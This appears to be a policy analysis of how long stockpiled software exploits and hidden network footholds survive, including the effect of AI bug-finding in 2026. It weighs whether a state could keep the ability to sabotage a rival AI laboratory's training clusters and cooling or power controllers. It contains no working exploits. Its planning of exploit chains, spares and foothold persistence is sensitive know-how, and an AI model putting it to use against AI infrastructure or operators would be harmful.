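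The estimate's main weakness for judging a threat held in reserve is that it leaves out the 21 exploits that makers disabled by revising their code. RAND had reason to omit them, because it was studying whether governments should keep flaws secret or report them, and nobody had discovered these flaws. But an attacker still loses the exploit if the target's system is up to date. The omission may be serious, because researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because of code changes, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. But in BUSBY's own records, outsiders published more than three times as many flaws as revisions removed, which suggests the opposite.

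The estimate also leaves out exploits that BUSBY bought from other researchers. Outsiders published seven of those after an average of 521 days. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but a state that buys its exploits may lose them sooner than one that builds them, perhaps because the seller or an earlier buyer also knows the flaw.

An attacker would benefit from knowing in advance which exploits will last. Smeets's theory predicts that the type of vulnerability affects how long an exploit lasts. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant differences in lifetime between types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, or kinds of exploit, but each group contained so few published flaws that they could easily have missed a real difference.

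### Rediscovery

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.76% of a stock of zero-days each year. A few months later, *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), reported a much higher rate, based on how often different people independently found the same flaw. The first version covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, according to Sophos's news site Naked Security. It put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20% (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). Herr and colleagues revised the overall figure down to 12.7% that October, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

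The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues examined flaws that someone had already disclosed, in popular products that many people search for bugs. If one person can find a flaw using common tools, someone else probably can too. BUSBY's researchers were more skilled than most, and they chose flaws they could turn into reliable exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups may also search differently, for example by reading code by hand where others use automated testing.

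The studies also start counting at different events. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. An attacker who keeps a flaw secret makes no such disclosure, so the Harvard figures don't translate directly into a yearly risk for a stockpile.

Even so, RAND's 5.76% is probably too low as a yearly risk. It is the median of the rates for individual years, which varied widely, so a few years with high rates hardly affect it. The denominator of those rates also includes exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those of uncertain status. In the survival analysis, outsiders published 26 of the 127 flaws, about a fifth, within a year of BUSBY finding them. That is close to the rate Herr and colleagues found for Android.

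Neither study measures how often someone else finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on how the US government decides which flaws to disclose, points out that critics of secrecy mostly worry about rival intelligence agencies finding the same flaws, while RAND measured how often flaws became public. A rival government that found the flaw an attacker planned to use could quietly have it fixed at its own AI laboratories, and the attacker would still believe the exploit worked.

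### The odds that an exploit survives

If an exploit's risk of failing is the same in every year, however old it is, the chance that it still works after *t* years is

S(t) = exp(−t/L)

where L is the average life. RAND's 6.9 years corresponds to a failure rate of 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year. The chance of surviving one year is then exp(−1/6.9), or about 0.87.

An attacker may need several exploits in sequence, such as one to enter the office network, one to gain wider permissions, one to cross into the data centre and one to take over a controller. Each has about a 0.87 chance of surviving a year. If all four have to work and their failures are independent, the chance that the whole chain survives a year is exp(−4/6.9), or about 0.56. The chain lasts about 21 months on average, a quarter of the 6.9-year average for a single exploit.

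Other causes of failure add to the exploit's yearly failure rate. Suppose the target replaces the vulnerable product every three years on average, at times the attacker can't predict. That adds 0.333 a year to RAND's rate of 0.145, so the exploit's average life against this target falls to about 2.1 years and its chance of surviving one year to 0.62. When a target changes its equipment often, the replacement schedule affects the exploit's life more than the rate at which outsiders find flaws.

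The formula also overestimates the survival rates of new exploits. The table compares its results with the rates that Ablon and Bogart estimated directly from their data. Both columns assume that a chain consists of four independent exploits of the same age.

| Years since discovery | One exploit, formula | One exploit, RAND data | Chain of four, formula | Chain of four, RAND data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
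| 1 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

About 21% of the exploits failed in their first year, but only about 10% of the survivors failed in the second, probably because the flaws that are easiest to find are found first. Ablon and Bogart considered a constant failure rate good enough for such a small sample, though they acknowledge that it overstates survival in the first two years. At the constant rate, a state with a new chain of four exploits would have a slightly better than even chance of still having it a year later, but at the observed first-year rate the chance is about two in five. An exploit that has already lasted a year is more likely to survive the next year than a new one, so a state that keeps replacing failed exploits always has some in their riskiest period.

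Exploits don't always fail independently, either. According to Ablon and Bogart, after researchers learned that Stuxnet's makers had used font-related flaws, so many looked for similar ones that they nearly eliminated the whole class. Ablon and Bogart also found that 24 of BUSBY's exploits relied on flaws very close in the code to ones that had become public. Software vendors had patched 13 of those 24 by March 2016.

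Such common-cause failures make chains last longer but make spares less useful. A chain breaks when any one of its exploits fails, so it lasts longer if the failures tend to coincide. If all four exploits always failed together, the chain would survive a year with probability 0.87 instead of 0.56. A spare helps only if it still works when the first exploit fails. With two independent exploits for the same job, the chance of losing both within a year is under 2%, but it rises to about 13% if they always fail together.

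### When a patch takes effect

RAND measured an exploit's life only until an outsider published the flaw. But an exploit keeps working against a particular target until that target installs the fix or stops using the product. A fix usually exists by the time a flaw becomes public, so any further delay is mostly up to the users. Hall and Rowe cite an analysis of 46,310 vulnerabilities found up to 2011, which concluded that makers were by then patching 80% of vulnerabilities before disclosure.

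The delay between a patch's release and its installation can last for years. In April 2014 the US government warned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that already had a patch. About 600,000 websites were at risk, and two months later only half had installed the patch. A search in January 2017 still found nearly 200,000 vulnerable devices. Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017, and in May criminals used the exploit to spread the WannaCry ransomware. In July a scan still found 50,000 vulnerable machines.

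These counts are about a decade old, and they describe the internet users who were slowest to update their software rather than a well-staffed AI company that expects an attack.

A patch also helps attackers who didn't know about the flaw, because they can study what the maker changed. Hall and Rowe describe a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched on 11 November 2014. An exploit for it was public the next day, and attackers were using it by the 14th. So once the maker patches the flaw behind a state's secret exploit, other attackers may soon use the same flaw, which gives the target more reason to install the patch quickly.

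Users often have good reasons to delay installing a patch. It can break other software, so many organisations test it first, and installing it may require several restarts. Operators of industrial equipment have more reason to wait, since restarting a controller can mean stopping the machinery, and they may put off patching until a planned shutdown. Many small devices with built-in computers cannot receive updates. The Ukrainian electricity company that Sandworm attacked in October 2022 was running outdated control software.

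Makers of industrial systems also release updates less often. In another RAND report, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. Each update might accidentally remove the flaw an exploit relies on, so the owner of a phone exploit has to check it about nine times as often as the owner of an industrial one.

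Tierney and colleagues also estimated how long flaws last in different products, using 233 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2022. They counted the days from the last major release before a flaw's discovery to the patch. The median was 63 days for desktop software, 91 for phones, 167 for industrial control systems and 510 for business infrastructure such as mail servers and routers. These periods are much shorter than RAND's earlier figure of 6.9 years, partly because a flaw may be much older than the last major release and because the sample contains only flaws that somebody found and the maker patched. The figures are more useful for comparing products, though only eight of the flaws were in industrial systems and ten in business infrastructure.

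An exploit for an AI data centre's cooling or power controllers would therefore probably outlast one for the software that runs the training jobs, unless the company patches both with equal care.

### Whether a cyber weapon works only once

An exploit that survives the wait may still fail after its first use. *The Damoclean sword of offensive cyber*, an article on cyber weapons and collective security, calls such weapons "typically single use", because an attack gives them away. Hall and Rowe think this overstates the problem. For the attack to fail the next time, several things have to happen first:

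1. The victim notices that it has been attacked.
2. Investigators find the flaw that the attacker used.
3. They take the weapon apart and identify patterns by which security software can recognise it.
4. The maker of the product, or someone else, writes a patch and tests it.
5. The maker distributes the patch.
6. Users install it on every affected system.

An attacker can reuse an exploit, against the same victim or others, until defenders discover it, develop a patch and install it. Hall and Rowe cite research on zero-day attacks that went undetected for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. Even after a patch was released for EternalBlue, the exploit still worked on computers without the patch. The WannaCry attack used it two months after the patch, and Sandworm used it again in June 2017 to spread NotPetya.

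These examples are less informative about an overt attack on a single AI project. When a training cluster goes down, its owner knows at once that something is wrong. The owner can protect itself without completing all six steps, by disconnecting the affected machines or switching off the vulnerable service while it waits for a patch. Hall separates mass-market malware, whose makers count on users being slow to patch, from highly tailored weapons meant to do their damage in a single use. An attack built for one laboratory's cluster belongs with the tailored weapons, so the attacker should probably plan to use it there only once, unless the sabotage is covert and the developers mistake it for an ordinary bug.

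An attacker might also use one exploit against several laboratories that run the same product. Hall suggests that an attacker could strike dispersed targets at the same time, or one after another if the victims keep the attacks secret. Striking in sequence is riskier, because the first victim may tell the supplier, and the supplier's patch would then be available to the other laboratories. A state that threatens several AI projects with the same exploit may therefore be unable to stop the second after attacking the first.

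## How AI bug-finding changes the life of stockpiled exploits

RAND's estimates of how long exploits last come from a period when people found software flaws by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input and watching for crashes. In 2026, AI models began finding thousands of serious flaws. No comparable study has yet measured how long secret exploits last since then. The available evidence suggests that exploits in popular software will have much shorter lives, while those in industrial equipment will be less affected. AI also makes replacements easier to find, so a state may still be able to maintain a stock of working exploits if it finds new ones fast enough.

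### From one flaw to thousands

In 2024, Google's Project Zero used an AI model to find a previously unknown software flaw, the first such discovery by an AI model, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The flaw was in SQLite, a small database engine built into many other programs. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

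In August 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in open-source code, and seven teams' systems searched it. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws without human help and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11.

According to IAPS, reports of AI-discovered flaws still came in single or double digits for most of that year. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software. On 7 April, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar one. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in its first month the project, with about 50 partners, found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity,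 including 6,202 in open-source projects.

| Search | Software searched | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | SQLite | 1 | 1 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Open-source programs with planted flaws | 54 planted, 18 real | Patches for 43 planted, 11 real |
| Anthropic, to 22 May 2026 | Open-source software; flaws reported in 281 projects | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 |
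| Anthropic, to 2 November 2026 | Open-source software; flaws reported in 680 projects | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 629 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Both sets count only flaws that people had reviewed and reported to the maintainers, the programmers who look after an open-source project. The much larger totals in the news include "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude reports, before anyone has examined it.

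Later models have continued the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days by itself during testing, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 finds flaws better than its predecessors (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour run in which the security company Chainguard used Mythos to search a single open-source project for flaws. Chainguard confirmed over a dozen, most of which would let an attacker run commands without logging in.

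Some security experts doubted the early results. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes a flaw's details once the period for fixing it has ended. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the company Rival Security traced one of Mythos's celebrated finds to a public entry already in the model's training data. It also reports that Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, ran Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code and thought the results were no more advanced than those of existing tools.

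Stenberg's test is weak evidence about ordinary software, because experts had already searched curl unusually thoroughly. He has also become more positive since. The slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe a shift from invented flaws and fake crash logs to large volumes of high-quality reports. His remaining complaint is that AI is weak at judging whether a bug matters for security. In November VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner. Even if half of all reports were wrong in this way, the models would still have found thousands of real vulnerabilities within a year.

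### Google's count of disclosures and attacks

The broadest data on the effects of AI bug-finding come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. It counts entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of vulnerabilities. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that new entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

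Even so, attackers exploited more vulnerabilities, about 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 a month the year before. Google thinks that most of the growth came from n-days (vulnerabilities that are already public) and that attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. Zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11, although *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a jump to 22 in August. These figures cover only exploits that someone used and Google learned about, so a government could have doubled its secret stock without affecting them.

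Google also compared vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered with all the others. Half of the AI group allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on a machine over a network, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 58% of the AI group medium-risk and 39% low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the rest. That leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings, so the difference is in the shares rated low and medium. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but were still only about 3% of the total.

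The comparison depends on how well Google identified the AI group. CVE entries have no standard tag for AI discovery, so Google labels these vulnerabilities only as "likely" AI-discovered. It believes public data undercount them, partly because cloud companies often fix a flaw in their own systems without requesting an entry. Google also attributes much of the difference in severity to researchers' tendency to use AI on important infrastructure. The figures therefore don't show that AI would find more serious flaws than people if both searched the same code.

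Google reports that one group of attackers was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and that five more groups followed within seven days. An AI agent called Hacktron had discovered the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives VulnCheck's figures for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Their median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. IAPS cites a much larger fall, from an average of 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026, but that series may exaggerate the change. If it groups vulnerabilities by the date of disclosure, it can include recent ones only if attackers exploited them quickly, because the slower cases haven't happened yet.

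For an attack on one laboratory that patches promptly, the doubling of disclosures matters more than the faster exploitation of publicly known flaws, which matters little. Any newly disclosed flaw could be one the attacking state has stockpiled. As a rough guide, if the risk to a secret exploit had doubled along with disclosures, the average exploit life of 6.9 years that RAND estimated would fall to about three and a half.

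AI companies' software is also attracting more attention. Google counted more than 1,500 new vulnerabilities in AI-related products in 2026, including 212 in programs that run trained models for users, such as vLLM and Ollama. Google had not yet seen anyone use a zero-day against AI infrastructure. An attacker targeting an AI project therefore has many new flaws to choose from, but defenders are finding them too.

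### From sparse to dense search

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, the AI researcher Timothée Chauvin explains why old exploits should now fail sooner. An attacker's usable zero-days are those it has found minus those the defender has also found. Until recently, skilled labour was scarce, and each side could search only a small part of the world's code. The two sides seldom looked in the same place, so the attacker kept nearly everything it found. Chauvin calls this sparse sampling. Fuzzing made little difference, because it takes work to set up for each program and much important code was never fuzzed.

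AI models need far less preparation, so defenders can run them on almost any of their code. As attackers and defenders each search more of it, they increasingly find the same flaws, which Chauvin calls dense sampling. At the extreme, defenders find every flaw and attackers have no zero-days left.

A simple model shows what happens before that limit. Suppose a body of software contains *N* flaws, the attacker finds a share *a* of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes a share *d*. The attacker's usable stock is then

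K = N × a × (1 − d)

The table applies this to 1,000 flaws, with both sides searching equally well.

| Share that each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can still use | Chance that a given exploit survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 10 | 99% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 75% | 750 | about 188 | 25% |
| 95% | 950 | about 48 | 5% |

The attacker's stock grows from about 10 usable flaws to 250 before it starts to shrink, but the chance that any particular exploit survives falls the whole time. This weakens a threat tied to one target even while the stock is growing, because the attack may need a particular exploit that nothing else in the stock can replace.

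The model assumes that the two searches are independent, which favors the attacker. Chauvin expects that an attacker and a defender who review the same code with the same AI model would find mostly the same flaws. If each found half of the 1,000 flaws, but the defender's half included 90% of the attacker's, the attacker would be left with 50 instead of 250.

There is some direct evidence that different people find the same flaws. Stenberg's slides list duplicate reports as a regular problem and attribute them to several people running the same tools. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's records had two findings marked as duplicates in September. By November, the records had about 1,654. This increase is weak evidence, because some of the duplicates may be flaws that Claude reported twice, and part of the increase may come from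 better record-keeping.

Two searchers can also find the same flaw because one hears about the other's work. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. His AI agents found a flaw before any public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what it was about. So a state that quietly warns one supplier to protect itself could give the flaw away to anyone who notices that the supplier is working on something.

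The share of severe flaws already found is disputed. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together probably found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code Mythos Preview reviewed. He argues that most such flaws are easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines, and that nobody had previously read much of this code with security in mind. The exceptions he gives are some memory-handling errors, errors that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. He accepts that each new generation of models might instead keep finding subtler flaws. Anthropic's growing totals don't settle the question, because its search has also spread to more projects.

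### Failures that come together

Long shelf lives depended on people searching for flaws independently, but a stock of exploits is also safer if its exploits fail at different times. AI search weakens this protection too. When a company releases a better model, many software makers can scan their code again within weeks. An attacker could then lose an exploit for the office network, its spare and the exploit for the training cluster's software because of the same release. Owning more exploits protects against this common-cause failure only if the extra ones rely on flaws that the new model still misses.

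An exploit's age also becomes a weaker sign that it will keep working. In RAND's data, exploits became less likely to fail once they had survived a year. But a model that reads every line may easily find a flaw that human reviewers missed for ten years. The flaw's past survival helps predict its future survival only if similar models have already searched the same code.

Attackers can adapt by looking for flaws where defenders don't. Chauvin notes that they already use public fuzzing reports to find the parts of many programs that fuzzing hasn't reached. A state could also run the available models on the software its exploits target and rely only on flaws the models miss. Its stock would be smaller, but the remaining exploits would probably last longer, until a stronger model appeared.

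### The lag between finding and fixing

An exploit can keep working after a defender's model finds the flaw, because someone still has to fix it. Two counts of the fixes differ, but both show repair far behind discovery. By November 2026, as far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the vulnerabilities it had reported to them, up from 6% in May. VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed among Anthropic's 37,966 findings, and said Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but just 15 fixes.

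The reason is mostly a shortage of people. Stenberg writes that each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer, while the repair itself is usually quick. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches, according to the company's May update as quoted by longform.social. When Anthropic widened access to its bug-finding models in October, experts still regarded fixing flaws as the bottleneck, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

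Users then have to install the patch, and industrial operators are the slowest to do so. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial systems, in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. IAPS also observed in April that Glasswing seemed to leave out the big makers of industrial controllers, such as Siemens and Rockwell. The useful life of exploits for the machines that cool and power a data centre has therefore probably shortened less than that of exploits for its ordinary software.

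An exploit for a flaw in this queue still works, but the maintainer and the finder know about the flaw, and a rumour could lead others to it. The AI company that found it may also run the same software in its own data centres. If so, it could repair its own copy or switch off the affected feature long before the rest of the world has a patch. The exploit may then keep working almost everywhere except at the company the attacker wants to sabotage.

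### Shorter lives and faster replacement

Suppose AI search has cut the average life of an exploit to two years, or even six months. These values are illustrations, not estimates. The table shows what the survival formula from the RAND example gives for them, again with a chain of four exploits that fail independently.

| Average life | One exploit, after six months | One exploit, after a year | Chain of four, after six months | Chain of four, after a year |
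|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (RAND) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 2 years | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 6 months | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

If each exploit lasts two years on average, a state that finished its chain of four and then left it alone would have about a 14% chance of finding it intact a year later. If the average is six months, it would have almost no chance. If all four exploits always failed together, these chances would be 61% and 14%.

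The calculation leaves out replacement, which AI has also made faster. IAPS writes that a sophisticated exploit could take people days or weeks to develop, and that researchers using models older than Mythos had already produced some in hours. If an exploit lasts *L* on average and its owner needs *R* to replace it after it fails, then over a long period the owner has a working one for a share of the time equal to

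A = L / (L + R)

An exploit that lasts 6.9 years and takes six months to replace is available 93% of the time. One that lasts six months and takes a week to replace is available 96% of the time. But if the shorter-lived exploit also takes six months to replace, it is available only 50% of the time, and the chance that four such exploits all work at a given moment is about 6%.

Fast replacement can therefore make up for short exploit lives, but *R* includes more than the time a model needs to find a flaw. The owner must first notice that the old exploit has failed, then find a new flaw in something the target runs, and make the new exploit work with the rest of the attack.

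### Who gains

A stockpile built before 2026 has probably lost some of its value. Governments that can produce exploits quickly are better off for now. IAPS suggests that states with a lot of computing power could train specialised AI systems to search a target's particular software for flaws on demand, instead of keeping a fixed inventory. This would suit MAIM better than a stockpile does. If a state discovered, two weeks after a rival crossed the threshold, that its chosen exploit no longer worked, it might have time to find another, though it would still need access to the rival's systems to use it.

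To produce exploits with AI, an attacker needs the target's software. Models find flaws most easily in source code, so *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on open-source programs, including those inside commercial products. AI companies use plenty of open-source software, but they keep much of their training code private. A state would have to steal that code and steal it again whenever it changed substantially, while the company could scan every version before using it.

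The state that most wants to sabotage a leading AI project is likely to have weaker models than the project. In April, IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. If the leader uses its newest model to search its own systems, a state with an older model will mostly find flaws that the leader has already removed. The state can partly compensate by using more computing time and searching neglected products, and it needs only a few flaws, while the defender has to fix nearly all of them. Those advantages may be enough against a careless company, but they are a poor basis for threatening to stop whichever project gets ahead.

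In the long run, exploit producers may also run short of flaws. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that if technology companies use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, police and intelligence agencies that buy hacking tools could have fewer left to exploit. Schneier predicted in September that the number of vulnerabilities found would keep rising as AI improves and then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, but he did not say when. Chauvin expects defenders to win eventually, after a rough period in 2026 and 2027 while users are slow to install patches.

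Attackers using AI have already lost at least one exploit before they could use it widely. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used an AI model to build a zero-day exploit that bypassed a popular administration tool's second login check. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group planned to attack many victims at once, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker patched it. Mistakes in the group's code had probably hindered the plan as well.

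### Keeping flaws secret

The companies that sell exploits to governments are adjusting to shorter exploit lifespans. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), written for the security firm Margin Research, proposes the name "half-day" for a zero-day in software that frontier AI models search intensively. The exploit still works, but a buyer has to assume that it will expire sooner than an ordinary zero-day, and decide much earlier whether to use it or give it up.

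She also thinks popular products will be affected most, because leading offensive researchers have joined companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and are training models on the software they know best. Half-days carry further risks for buyers. A government may pay for an exploit that duplicates several it already has, or that a rival also owns. If the seller found the flaw using an AI system run by another company, that company may know about it too. An agency can avoid this by running models on its own computers, but a state without good models of its own would have to choose between keeping the flaw secret and using a better model.

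The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws it finds or keep them secret. Officials from several agencies weigh the usefulness of a secret flaw against the danger of leaving the country's own systems exposed. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that the large number of vulnerabilities discovered by AI requires changes to this process. Daniel coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, which used an earlier version of the process.

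The case for changing the process starts with its charter, published in 2017, under which officials consider how likely others are to find a flaw and review once a year the flaws they keep secret. The low rediscovery rate that RAND found favoured secrecy, since an enemy rarely had the same flaw. If rivals now search the same code with similar models, a secret flaw is more dangerous to the side keeping it and useful for less time. An annual review is also too slow for exploits that last six months, and a committee can't discuss thousands of flaws one by one. On the other hand, telling the maker about a flaw achieves less if someone else is about to report it, and makers with hundreds of reports waiting may not fix it soon.

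The US government is meanwhile trying to get software patched faster. It has created Gold Eagle under Executive Order 14409 as a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that advanced AI models find, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts found the government's promises overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. If it does, it will also shorten the life of any exploits that American agencies hold for the same software, including any meant for a rival's AI project.

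## How long hidden access to a network survives

Even if all of a state's exploits still work, it can lose its hidden foothold in the target's network, and with it access to the machines it wants to disable. Public evidence on how long footholds last is weaker than the evidence on exploits, because only the intruders know about the footholds that defenders have missed. For a well-defended target, a planner could reasonably put the chance that a foothold lasts a year anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

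### Why access and exploits fail separately

An intruder may need an exploit only once, to get in. After that, the intruder can log in with an employee's stolen password, which still works after the software's maker patches the flaw, so access can outlast the exploit by years. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the security firm's yearly review of the break-ins it investigates, finds that state-backed spies often prefer stolen passwords to malware because passwords leave less for security software to detect.

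If the defenders find and close the foothold, even a perfect exploit for a pump controller deep inside the data centre is useless until the attacker gets in again. Getting back in may be easy if the victim never learns how the intruder entered. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), investigators could not establish the entry route in 34% of the intrusions of 2024. Even a known intruder can be hard to remove. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post that accompanied the latest review, that one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, routinely survives both standard clean-ups and restarts.

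### Mandiant's dwell-time figures

Mandiant has published a median dwell time, the number of days from an intruder's entry to its detection, for every year since 2011. The table separates cases that victims discovered themselves from those they heard about from outside, whether from the police, another company or the attacker. Mandiant's separate medians for these two groups start in 2015, and its figures for the share of very long cases start in 2018.

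| Year | Median days, all cases | Found by the victim | Notice from outside | Share found by the victim | Share lasting over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% | – |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% | – |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% | – |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% | – |
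| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% | 19% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% | 21% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% | 14% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% | 8% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% | 11% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% | 6% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% | 8% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% | 6% |

These medians describe a mixture of very different intruders, so they don't measure how long a state keeps its access to a rival's network. If they did, half of all footholds would now be gone within two weeks, and nobody could hold an attack in reserve for long.

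Criminals who use ransomware lock a victim's files and demand payment, which reveals their presence. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) found that intruders went undetected for a median of five days in ransomware cases in 2023 and 13 days in all others. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2022 that the growth of ransomware was lowering the overall median, while 8% of Mandiant's cases had still lasted more than a year and a half. Ransomware doesn't explain the whole decline, because the median for other intrusions also fell, from 17 days in 2022 to 13 in 2023, which suggests that defenders had improved.

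Espionage cases are a much better comparison for a state preparing sabotage. Their median in 2025 was 122 days, almost nine times the overall median. Mandiant thinks these cases, and those of North Koreans who got remote jobs under false identities, probably explain why the overall median rose that year. The jump in the column for outside notices is harder to interpret. Outsiders had probably not become slower to give notice, because the median for notices from anyone other than the attacker was 26 days in both 2024 and 2025.

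Even the espionage figure covers only intrusions that somebody detected. Mandiant lacks the kind of owner's records that RAND used for exploits, so its data omits an intruder who is still undetected after six years. Finding such an intruder can make defenders look worse because it raises the dwell-time figure. In 2018 Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, acknowledged this effect but said that uncovering intrusions several hundred days old was good news, Security Intelligence reported.

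The date an intrusion began is also uncertain. Investigators can date it only from the earliest trace they find, and many organisations keep logs for just 90 days to save money. Some intrusions are therefore older than reported.

### Intrusions that lasted for years

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, has entered American electricity, water, transport and communications networks. In February 2024, US agencies that had investigated some of these break-ins said the group had kept access to certain victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt the services in a crisis, which makes this the closest known parallel to keeping the ability to sabotage an AI project in reserve.

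The best-documented victim is a small public utility that supplies electricity and water to two towns in Massachusetts. Dragos, the security company that helped the utility, describes the intrusion in its case study *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* (2025). The intruders had entered by February 2023 and stayed for about 300 days, collecting data on the utility's operational systems, the computers that run physical equipment.

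Accounts differ on who discovered the intrusion. CyberInsider credits an FBI warning shortly before Thanksgiving 2023, while WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025), a notice from the water industry's security centre, credits the utility. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the utility was still installing Dragos's monitoring system at the time. According to CyberInsider, installation began in August, so the intruders went unnoticed for about three months after that. The service in which Dragos's own analysts search for intruders was not yet fully running.

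Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, spies on telephone companies. Mandiant thinks it has probably been active since 2020 and says it kept access to some networks for several years. Cisco's security researchers reported in February 2025 that the group had stayed in one network for more than three years, and that it had nearly always entered networks with valid passwords. Investigators found the group partly by luck. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in January 2025 that her staff had first noticed the group on government networks, before knowing who it was, and that this helped investigators uncover the wider campaign against telephone companies.

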